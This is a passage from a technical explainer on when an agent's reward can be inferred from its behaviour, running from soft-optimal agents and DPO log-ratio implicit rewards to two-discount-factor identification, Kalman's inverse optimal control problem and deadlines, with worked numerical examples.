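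Someone who needs only the best policy can tolerate a less accurate model of the agent. The Boltzmann-rational model identifies the optimal policies for any agent that tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often. Soft-optimal agents may not take the optimal actions most often, because the bonus for randomness can draw them towards states with many options.

Mistaking one of these models for the other makes little difference in the running example. If the agent with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 were Boltzmann-rational, moving to B and staying there would have an advantage of 2.77 over staying in A, instead of 2.89.

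Skalse and Abate then show that a small error about the agent's policy can lead to a large error about its reward. They measure the difference between rewards by the STARC distance, where 1 means that the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. For any choice rule that varies continuously with the reward, two rewards at almost the maximum distance can produce almost identical policies. Suppose the only reward in the two-state world is 0.01 for staying in B. With λ = 1, the agent stays there 50.3% of the time. If the reward is −0.01, it stays 49.7% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by less than one percentage point may infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate note that their proof establishes this problem only near the zero reward, where the agent is almost indifferent between actions, and that requiring a minimum size would exclude such rewards.

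Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are harder to exclude. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in either can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which is nearly as far as an unrelated reward. For the discount factor, this happens because a shaping term built with one discount factor leaves a direct reward under another, as it did with the running robot. If the potential of A is 1,000 and the error is 0.01, the agent appears to gain or lose 10 on every arrival in A, far more than the gaps of 1.39 and 2.20 in its policy.

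Experiments with simulated people confirm that the choice rule matters. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom, a short-sighted person saw only the bottom reward and went there. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, although the person had never considered the top one.

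Hong and colleagues defend the use of imperfect models, but they first show how such models can fail. In any problem with continuous actions, for any set of observed choices, one can construct an agent that stays as close as desired to the assumed rule and yet leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. But the construction distorts the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and there is no reason to expect real biases to do that.

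Hong and colleagues then prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the agent's true policy and the assumed one. The proof requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the parameters, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. They also give a navigation problem in which this condition fails.

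Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence is proportional to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single set of reward parameters, so the observer never has to choose between shaped versions of the same reward. Their guarantee therefore applies to problems where the form of the reward is already known.

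Each experiment had one unknown number to infer. In grid worlds, this was the reward at the goal, and the simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad. Errors in the inferred number stayed small when the assumed policy was close to the true one.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Someone who assumed near-perfect play would take the crash site as evidence of where the pad was. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the imitation policy into the assumed model, the estimated position of the pad moved steadily closer to the true one.

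## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers who train a language model set the number that corresponds to λ, the weight on randomness, and they usually know the model that training started from. If training has reached its optimum, they can use these and the trained model's probabilities to calculate how much each word adds to the value of an unfinished answer.

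### The log-ratio identity

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action a is the next token. Each token leads to exactly one next state. Suppose that a finished answer earns a reward R, that nothing earns a reward before the end, and that there is no discounting. Developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The trained policy π maximises the average of

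R − β Σ log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own choices, the log-ratio in a state is the KL divergence between the two policies there, so departing from the reference always has a cost. If the reference chose all tokens with equal probability, the penalty would equal the last section's entropy bonus up to a constant.

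The solution is the soft-optimal policy again, now with the reference probabilities as weights. Let the soft value V of a finished answer be its reward, and write sa for the text s with token a added. Working backwards from the end, every unfinished answer has the soft value

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(V(sa)/β)

and the best policy is

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms gives

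β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = V(sa) − V(s)

So β times a token's log-ratio is the rise in value that the token brings. Adding these up along the answer cancels the values in between, just as the potentials cancelled in reward shaping. If s₀ is the prompt and s_t is the text after t tokens, then

β × (sum of the first t log-ratios) = V(s_t) − V(s₀)

This holds whether or not the network works out any values internally.

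The result here depends on the assumption that rewards come only at the end of the answer. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the identity for rewards that may come at any token, and the right-hand side is then r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s). A token may then have a high log-ratio because it earned a reward immediately or because it led to a state with a higher value. Rewards that come only at the end remove this ambiguity, and they leave one free number for each prompt, whereas the last section had one for each state.

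### An example with two tokens

Take β = 1 and a prompt for which the reference starts its answer with token x or token y, each with probability 0.5. After x the reference goes on to a correct answer with probability 0.8, and after y with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The soft value after x is log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865, and the others follow in the same way:

| Text so far | Chance of success under the reference | Soft value | Reference's probability | Trained model's probability |
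|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | 0.620 | | |
| Prompt, then x | 0.8 | 0.865 | 0.5 | 0.639 |
| Prompt, then y | 0.2 | 0.295 | 0.5 | 0.361 |

The log-ratio of x is log(0.639/0.5) = 0.245, which is the rise in value from 0.620 to 0.865. The log-ratio of y is −0.325, which is the fall from 0.620 to 0.295.

Later tokens determine whether the answer is correct, so training changes their probabilities too. After x, the trained model finishes correctly with probability 0.916 instead of 0.8, and the log-ratio of the correct ending is 0.135. The log-ratios of a correct answer that starts with x therefore add up to 0.380, which equals the answer's reward (1) minus the value of the prompt.

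Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to this prompt changes the soft values to 5.620, 5.865 and 5.295. Their differences stay the same, so the policy does too. An observer who has only the probabilities cannot tell whether the 5 was added.

The same gap prevents comparisons between prompts. Suppose a second, easier prompt has a 0.9 chance of success whichever token comes first. Its first token has a log-ratio of 0, and the text after it has a soft value of 0.935. In the first prompt, x has a higher log-ratio, 0.245, but the text after it has a lower soft value, 0.865. One graded answer is enough to determine a prompt's soft value. If the observer learns that a correct answer to the first prompt earned 1, subtracting that answer's total log-ratio of 0.380 gives a soft value of 0.620 for the prompt.

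### Preferences between answers

Developers often know only which of two answers people prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual one for such choices, people prefer an answer with reward R₁ to one with reward R₂ with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward of each answer is V(s₀) plus β times its summed log-ratio. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels in R₁ − R₂, leaving β times the difference between their summed log-ratios.

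Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) uses this cancellation. It trains the model so that differences in β times the summed log-ratio predict the recorded preferences, without a separate reward model. The trained model and the reference together define an implicit reward. In the example, a correct answer's reward is 1 higher than a wrong one's, so people would prefer the correct answer 73% of the time. DPO doesn't need the value of a prompt, and it could not learn that value from its data, which contain no comparisons between prompts.

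The original derivation treated a whole answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same training objective follows when each token is an action, and that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model. They also placed the remaining freedom in the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to every token's logit in a state changes the Q-values read from the logits but not the probabilities.

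To test whether the log-ratios identify the tokens that matter, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The altered tokens received low log-ratios, and the log-ratios of the other tokens barely changed, even though the training data had graded only whole summaries. They present this as qualitative evidence that calls for larger studies.

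An answer with a negative log-ratio is not necessarily bad. Averaged over the reference's answers, β times the summed log-ratio equals −β times a KL divergence, which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example the average is 0.5 × 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.620 = −0.12, even though the trained model succeeds 73% of the time and the reference 50%. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training. Developers commonly train the reference on those same answers first, and any departure from the reference then lowers the answers' average log-probability.

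### Grading unfinished answers

An outcome reward model grades finished answers, and a process reward model grades every step. Step grades help choose between long solutions to maths problems, but training a process reward model normally requires a label for each step. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a language model complete the solution eight times from each step and counts how many completions are correct. A ten-step solution therefore takes 80 completions.

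In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model without step labels, using β times the summed log-ratio of a whole solution as the outcome reward, which indicates whether the solution is correct. They then use the same quantity, summed up to each step, as the value at that step, and the change in value from one step to the next as the step's reward.

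They prove that, for any two models, the sum up to a given token equals

β log E[exp(score of the finished answer / β)]

where the score is β times the summed log-ratio of the whole answer and the average is over the reference's ways of finishing it. This follows from the fact that the probability of a partial answer is the total probability of all its completions. In the example, after x, the trained model is 1.462 times as likely as the reference to write the correct answer and 0.538 times as likely to write the wrong one. The average over the reference's completions is 0.8 × 1.462 + 0.2 × 0.538 = 1.277, and its logarithm is 0.245, the log-ratio of x.

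The partial sums are averages of the model's own scores for finished answers, so they match the chances of success only as well as those scores do. The proof holds even if the model is not at any optimum, so it does not guarantee that the scores are right.

Yuan and colleagues call the result an expectation of the reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best outcomes. They prove that it lies between the ordinary average, which it approaches as β grows, and the maximum, which it approaches as β shrinks. For rewards of 0 and 1, the example gives:

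| Text so far | Average reward | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.05 | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then x | 0.8 | 0.865 | 0.989 | 1 |
| Prompt, then y | 0.2 | 0.295 | 0.920 | 1 |

With β = 0.05, the setting that Yuan and colleagues used, a start that fails four times out of five gets almost as high a value as one that succeeds four times out of five. They argue that a value between the ordinary average and the maximum should be more accurate than either, because the average is too low when the sampling model is too weak to find correct solutions, and the maximum is too high. This is plausible, but an intermediate value can still be further from the truth than the better of the two.

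They had a language model write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 maths problems and kept the one with the best step scores for each problem. Across three language models, a single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing by the log-ratios of a DPO-trained scorer raised this to 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd trained on the same data. A scorer trained with a simpler correct-or-incorrect loss reached 48.4% with about 1/39 of Math-Shepherd's computation.

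The untrained reference model reached 45.8% when it scored solutions by its own probabilities alone, so part of this success did not come from the log-ratios. Removing the reference from the trained scorer's calculation also made little difference.

The scorers were poor at solving the problems themselves. The reference answered 45.2% of the 500 problems correctly, and the DPO-trained scorer answered 25.8%. A model at the optimum of the penalised objective must get at least as much reward on average as the reference, because copying the reference would give the same reward with no penalty. So if correctness is the reward, the best scorer was far from the optimum that the identity assumes.

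### Implied values during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that trains a model with these step rewards. At each training step, the model writes four answers to every prompt and a program checks which are correct. PRIME uses the results to update a separate scoring model, then rewards each token based on the log-ratio of its probabilities under the scoring model and a fixed reference model. After 240 training steps, the average score on seven maths and coding benchmarks was 41.0, against 36.9 with rewards for final answers only.

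They also compared two uses of the log-ratios in a simpler training algorithm. The algorithm can treat the sum so far as a value and subtract it from the final reward, or it can use each log-ratio as the reward for its token. The average score was 37.8 with log-ratios as rewards, 36.6 with them as values, and 36.0 without them. Using them as values may have scored lower partly because the sum estimates V(s_t) − V(s₀), which differs from V(s_t) by the value of the prompt. This error is the same for every action, so it does not bias the average update, but it does make the updates noisier.

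Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, supply the missing constant from outside. Their method has no separate scoring model, and the trained model's own log-ratios define its values. Those values are ordinary expected returns, as in the opening section, and do not subtract the penalties for later departures from the reference. The policy weighs Q against the penalty for the current token only, and the identity gains a term:

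β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s) + β KL(s)

where KL(s) is the divergence between the two policies in state s. To see where the term comes from, note that Q(s, a) − β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] is the same for every action under the best policy. Averaging it over the policy's choices gives V(s) − β KL(s), and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + V(sa).

In the example, the model again finishes correctly with probability 0.916 after x and 0.405 after y, and these probabilities are now the values. It picks x with probability 0.625 instead of 0.639, because later penalties don't affect this choice, and the value of the prompt is 0.724. Picking x therefore raises the value by 0.916 − 0.724 = 0.192. Up to rounding, this equals the log-ratio of x, 0.223, minus the divergence, 0.032.

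Rearranging the identity gives a recurrence that computes each value from the one before:

V(sa) = V(s) + β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − β KL(s) − r(s, a)

Kang and colleagues start the recurrence from the average reward of a group of answers that the model has just written to the same prompt. They count the reward as part of the last step, so no reward remains afterwards and the final value must be zero. For a correct answer that starts with x, the calculation is 0.724 + 0.192 + 0.084 − 1 = 0. When the result is not zero, training adjusts the model to reduce its square. A second part of the training makes tokens with a higher implied advantage, β log [π/π_ref] − β KL, more likely.

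If six of the eight answers in a group are correct, the estimated starting value is 0.75 instead of 0.724. Every later value in the answer is off by the same amount, so the error does not change the differences in value between tokens.

Kang and colleagues compared VIMPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives every token in an answer the same credit, according to how far the answer's reward is above or below the group's average. Both started from a model with four billion parameters that scored 21.1 on average on four sets of maths problems. In some runs, they randomly flipped a quarter of the correct-or-incorrect grades during training. These are the percentages of correct answers:

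| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, noisy grades | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy grades | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO was ahead on every benchmark, but each result comes from a single training run, on maths only. The scores also measure the model's answers, not the accuracy of its implied values, which were probably rough. With the β of 0.0005 that Kang and colleagues used, a wrong answer in a group where three quarters are correct has a final value of zero only if the log-ratios minus the divergences add up to −0.75/0.0005 = −1,500, in an answer of at most 4,096 tokens. Training can move the total towards −1,500 and improve the model's answers without getting close to that figure.

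### How well log-ratios track success

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested the scores more directly. They compared log-ratio scores with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer to a language model and train it to produce a grade. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same data and the same loss. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each kind scored the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50:

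| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Log-ratios were better at judging maths and code after training on chat, but after training on maths they were no better than guessing on maths problems from another source.

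A smaller experiment suggests why. The training data contained four hand-written answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, with the agreeing answers marked as better. Both kinds of scorer ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit model was still right every time, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another. At the true optimum, answers with the same reward would have the same total log-ratio, however they were worded.

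Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good answers through its log-ratios without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing good answers does not by itself explain weak log-ratio scores. For a model to score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ, its probability of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = β = 1, a model that finds a correct answer once in a million attempts could learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one while still finding a correct answer fewer than three times in a million. They confirmed this on a task with graphs, where a correct answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Log-ratios identified the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, but the same model never produced a correct route.

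Log-ratios can also become less accurate as training goes on. In PRIME, Cui and colleagues trained a scoring model in advance and then froze it. It was accurate at first but gradually became less so as the model it was scoring changed. Scorers that kept learning from new answers became more accurate.

### When the penalty is weak, moving or unknown

Recovering values from log-ratios requires the correct β and reference model. An observer who took β to be 2 in the example would put the rise in value from x at 0.49 instead of 0.245. If the reference had assigned x probability 0.7, the trained model's 0.639 would mean that x lowers the value of the answer. An observer with only the trained model cannot tell whether x raises or lowers the value.

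The reference can also change during training. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) penalises a model for moving away from its previous version. The best policy for one update is then the previous policy multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and rescaled. The log-ratio between the final model and the original one sums the changes from many such updates, each with advantages from a different stage of training. By default, the method takes those advantages from the log-ratio between a separate DPO-trained model and that model's reference.

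Much current training has no penalty. Cui and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the model that answers the questions, so the values in PRIME come only from the separate scoring model. Kang and colleagues turned it off in their GRPO runs, following common practice, and note that weakening or removing it can improve reasoning.

The identity depends on the penalty. In the example, a model trained without it can learn to finish correctly after either token, so x and y are both worth 1. Like the agent in the two-state world that was indifferent between staying and moving, the model can then choose x and y in any proportion and still be optimal. Its log-ratios would depend on the course of training and would not measure value.

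## Two discount rates, and rewards of a restricted form

For a language model trained with a penalty, one graded answer determines the value of a prompt. In an MDP, an agent's policy leaves one number undetermined for every state, and an observer who never sees a reward must find those numbers some other way. A second policy can determine them if it comes from an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. Knowing that the reward has a restricted form, such as depending only on the state, can also determine them.

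### The same reward under two discount factors

Suppose two soft-optimal agents act in the two-state world with the original rewards and λ = 1. One has a discount factor of 0.5, and the other, more patient, has 0.9.

| Discount factor | Moves from A | Stays in B | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 79.4% | 1.76 | 2.46 |
| 0.9 | 66.5% | 84.4% | 10.94 | 11.70 |

The observer sees how often each agent takes each action, but not the agents' value functions. For either agent alone, any value function fits the observed behavior with a suitable choice of reward. Here the same reward has to fit both agents, so each agent's value function constrains the other's.

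Write d for V(B) − V(A) under the discount factor 0.5, and e for the same gap under 0.9. The formula that turns a policy and its values into a reward now gives two expressions for each difference between rewards:

r(B, stay) − r(A, stay) = 0.652 + 0.5 d = 0.924 + 0.1 e

r(A, move) − r(A, stay) = 0.348 − 0.5 d = 0.686 − 0.9 e

The constants come from the observed frequencies. For example, 0.686 is log(66.5/33.5), the log-odds that the more patient agent moves from A. Adding the two equations eliminates d and gives 1.000 = 1.610 − 0.8 e, so e = 0.76 and d = 0.70, which match the table.

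Staying in B therefore gives a reward 1 higher than staying in A, and moving from A gives the same reward as staying there. Likewise, the frequencies in B imply that moving from B gives a reward 1 lower than staying there. These are the original rewards up to an added constant, which would not change how either agent acts.

Cao and colleagues prove when this method works. Take two MDPs with the same states and actions, discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and transition probabilities P₁ and P₂. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

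w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. If the pair is value-distinguishing, two soft-optimal policies either have no reward in common or determine it up to an added constant. The reason is that if two rewards both fit, the differences between their value functions satisfy this equation. One of those differences must then be constant, so the rewards also differ by a constant.

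In the two-state world with discount factors 0.5 and 0.9, the equation for staying in A is 0.5 w₁(A) = 0.1 w₂(A), so w₂(A) = 5 w₁(A). Staying in B gives w₂(B) = 5 w₁(B). Moving from A then gives

w₁(A) − 0.5 w₁(B) = 5 w₁(A) − 4.5 w₁(B)

which holds only if w₁(A) = w₁(B). The pair is value-distinguishing, because only constant functions solve the equations.

Two arbitrary policies usually have no reward in common. In this world, the two agents can share a reward only if the log-odds of ending the step in B rise by the same amount in both states as the discount factor goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Here the log-odds rise by 0.34 in each state. If they rose in only one, either the agents would have different rewards or the model of how they choose would be wrong.

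Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Starting from six random guesses, they searched numerically for a reward that reproduced the policy for a discount factor of 0.95. The search matched the policy closely but found the wrong reward. When they required the reward to reproduce the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 as well, every search found the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

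### Small errors and uncontrollable events

The calculation is exact only if the observer knows the frequencies exactly. Solving for d and e involves dividing by the difference between the discount factors, so similar discount factors magnify errors. If the observer estimates the less patient agent's frequency of staying in B as 78.6% instead of 79.4%, the estimate of d changes by about 0.02 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but by about 0.5, most of its true size, with 0.5 and 0.51. The theorem holds for both pairs, but only the first is much use with real data.

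Cao and colleagues make this point for the general case. A system of linear equations is badly conditioned if it responds strongly to some changes in the unknowns and hardly at all to others, because small errors in the data then produce large errors in the solution. They measure conditioning by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest, where singular values are the factors by which the system stretches different inputs. They use the second smallest because the smallest is always zero, as the added constant has no effect.

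The second agent can also differ in its environment. In the section on soft-optimal agents, moving was changed to fail half the time. Two rewards fitted the earlier behaviour, but one implied that the agent would try to move from A 80% of the time after the change, and the other implied 96%. Watching the agent in the changed world would show which is right. The two worlds are value-distinguishing even with the same discount factor, provided that the reward for an attempt does not depend on whether it succeeds.

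Rolland and colleagues test the condition with a matrix. For each action, they place I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ are tables of transition probabilities, and then stack the results. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1 for n states. With three agents, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, one can instead stack the differences between the transition table of a reference action and those of the other actions, and this smaller matrix must have rank n − 1. In the two-state world, the difference between staying and moving has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required.

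The test can be unreliable when the transition probabilities are estimates, because tiny errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition for this case.

The method fails in some environments, however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be determined, even up to a constant, if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Suppose the two-state world also has weather, and the agent gets an extra 5 whenever it rains. The agent cannot affect the weather, so for any given discount factor, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. Stock market movements and customer demand have the same effect in economic models.

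The missing information may not matter. For example, an observer who knows nothing about the value of rain can still predict an agent's behaviour wherever the agent cannot control the weather, but not whether it would be better off somewhere drier. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour of two agents also yields the best policy in a third environment, even if the true reward remains uncertain.

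### Experiments on a greedy agent

A greedy agent's choices don't reveal log-odds, so its preferences have to be inferred from comparisons that an experimenter sets up. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities and an agent whose reward depends only on the state it arrives in.

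Their procedure first finds the best state. It pairs up the states and, for each pair, lets the agent choose between staying in its current state forever and switching to the other. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, and the preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable and offers the agent a choice in every other state. It can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, an agent in a state with reward 0.3 accepts the gamble at p = 0.5 and refuses it at p = 0.25. It accepts at p = 0.375, and each further offer halves the range in which the reward can lie. These searches also run in parallel,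 so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. About 20 experiments are enough to find 100 rewards to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh prove that two state rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Potential-based shaping with a non-constant Φ is ruled out because the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then depends on the state the agent leaves. Cao and colleagues' method also determines the scale of the reward, but only because it assumes that λ is known.

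Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so no experiment can rule out that an agent's reward is constant. Amin and Singh therefore guarantee the correct answer only for agents whose reward is not constant.

Real experimenters cannot send an agent anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which the experimenter can only add walls. In a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They estimated the rewards with a rule based on Ng and Russell's, which picks a reward that separates the observed policy from worse ones. They tried it on 100 random mazes with ten settings each. Even the best combination of a single maze and setting gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on some square.

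They instead choose each new maze so that, whatever the agent does in it, the result excludes as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They prove that after slightly more than n mazes, by a logarithmic factor, this rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan for n mazes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead study an agent that acts on behalf of a person in a series of tasks, sees a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person, and tries to keep the number of surprises small. They consider several ways of choosing the tasks.

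### Rewards that depend only on the state

Knowing that the reward depends only on the current state helps even without experiments. In the original two-state world, the agent receives a reward of 1 in B only if it stays. If it instead receives 1 in B whatever it does, the optimal policy is still to move from A and stay in B, and V* is still (1, 2).

With a reward of this form, both actions in A give the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The agent moves to B instead of staying in A, so an observer who knows the form of the reward can conclude that V(B) is at least V(A). This rules out V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0, which fitted the same policy when rewards could depend on the action.

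The general condition, which Amin and Singh restate from Ng and Russell's work, is that the expected value of the next state under the policy's action must be at least as high as under any other. With the reward written as a column R with one number per state, this is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

where P_π and P_a are the transition tables for the policy and for taking action a in every state. In the two-state world it reduces to r(B) ≥ r(A). With only two rewards to find, scale and shift are the only freedom left unless the rewards are equal. In larger worlds, an optimal policy still gives only inequalities and leaves the sizes of many gaps open.

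A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities also determine the size of the value gap. If λ = 1 and the reward depends only on the state, the log-odds of choosing B over A equal 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)) in both states. If the agent chooses B 80% of the time in both states, the log-odds are 1.39 and the value gap is 2.77.

This also makes the assumption testable. The agent in the earlier section moved from A 80% of the time and stayed in B 90% of the time. Its choices imply a gap of 2.77 in A but 4.39 in B, so no reward that depends only on the state can explain them. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, such a reward exists exactly when one value function accounts for the log-odds in every state. When none does, they suggest a least-squares compromise, which here gives a gap of 3.58.

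Even if such a reward exists, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either one from some common state by choosing different actions, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a deterministic environment, the policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Suppose a worker alternates between day and night states and can choose where to be during each. No state leads to a day under one action and a night under another, so days and nights are not linked. With γ = 0.5, adding 10 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 20 from every night state would leave the worker's choices unchanged, because each day's gain cancels the next night's discounted loss.

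Rolland and colleagues point out that this uniqueness condition is the same as their condition for two discount factors in one environment. Both methods work only if different actions lead to sufficiently different next states.

### Kalman's question about controllers

Control engineers usually try to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Suppose that x is a machine's distance from its target position, and that an adjustment u changes x to x + u. The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalises both distance from the target and large adjustments, and there is no discounting.

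The total future cost has the form Px² for some number P. The controller chooses u to minimise x² + u² + P(x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx with K = P/(1 + P). Substituting this into the cost equation gives P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and K = 0.618, which means the best controller removes about 62% of the remaining distance at each step.

An observer who measures K can recover P = K/(1 − K) = 1.618. If the observer knows only that the cost has the form qx² + ρu², with unknown weights q and ρ, the same calculation gives P = 1.618ρ and q = ρ. The policy therefore determines the cost and the value up to scale.

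Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller is enough to recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had looked for cost functions that lead to a given policy a year earlier, and solved some simple cases. The answer depends on which quadratic costs are allowed. Suppose that the cost can also include the product of x and u:

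| Cost per step | K | P | K with a discount factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + u² | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.414 |
| x² + 2xu + 2u² | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.562 |

Without discounting, the two controllers behave identically, but P differs by 1. The second cost is the first shaped with the potential x², which adds (x + u)² − x² = 2xu + u² to the cost of each step and subtracts x² from the total future cost. The assumption that the cost has no product term excluded this change. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two cost functions to lead to the same optimal controller when the dynamics are fixed.

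The last column shows how a second discount factor distinguishes the two costs. Cao and colleagues prove a general result for soft-optimal controllers of one-dimensional systems with random noise. A single controller leaves two coefficients of the quadratic value function undetermined, in addition to the constant, but controllers for two discount factors determine the quadratic reward up to a constant.

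The cost here cannot depend only on x. If it did, the best controller would go straight to the target, and K would be 1. Since K = 0.618, the cost must also penalize large adjustments.

### What a deadline reveals

An agent with a deadline becomes more short-sighted as it approaches, much as if its discount factor were falling. Suppose that a soft-optimal agent in the two-state world has the original rewards, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and that nothing has any value after the deadline:

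| Steps left | Moves from A | Stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% |

On the last step only the immediate reward counts. The policy splits evenly between the two actions in A, so they have the same reward. In B the log-odds of staying are 1, so the reward for staying is 1 higher than the reward for moving. With two steps left, the log-odds of moving from A are 0.31. This must be half the difference in value between B and A at the last step, so that difference is 0.62. The difference is 0.62 only if moving from B has the same reward as either action in A, so the observer can determine all four rewards up to a constant.

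Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which properties of an MDP make this possible in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random transitions and to any known final reward. Their theorem requires that there is some time at which the agent could be in any state, and that different action sequences produce enough independent patterns of discounted state visits. In deterministic environments where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough, which is two steps for the two-state world.

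Loops of different lengths can replace the option of staying. Cao and colleagues describe a world where the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. It can return to A in two steps or three, and because 2 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, seven steps are enough for it to be able to end in any of the three states. The worker who alternates between days and nights has no such pair of loops, so a deadline does not help.

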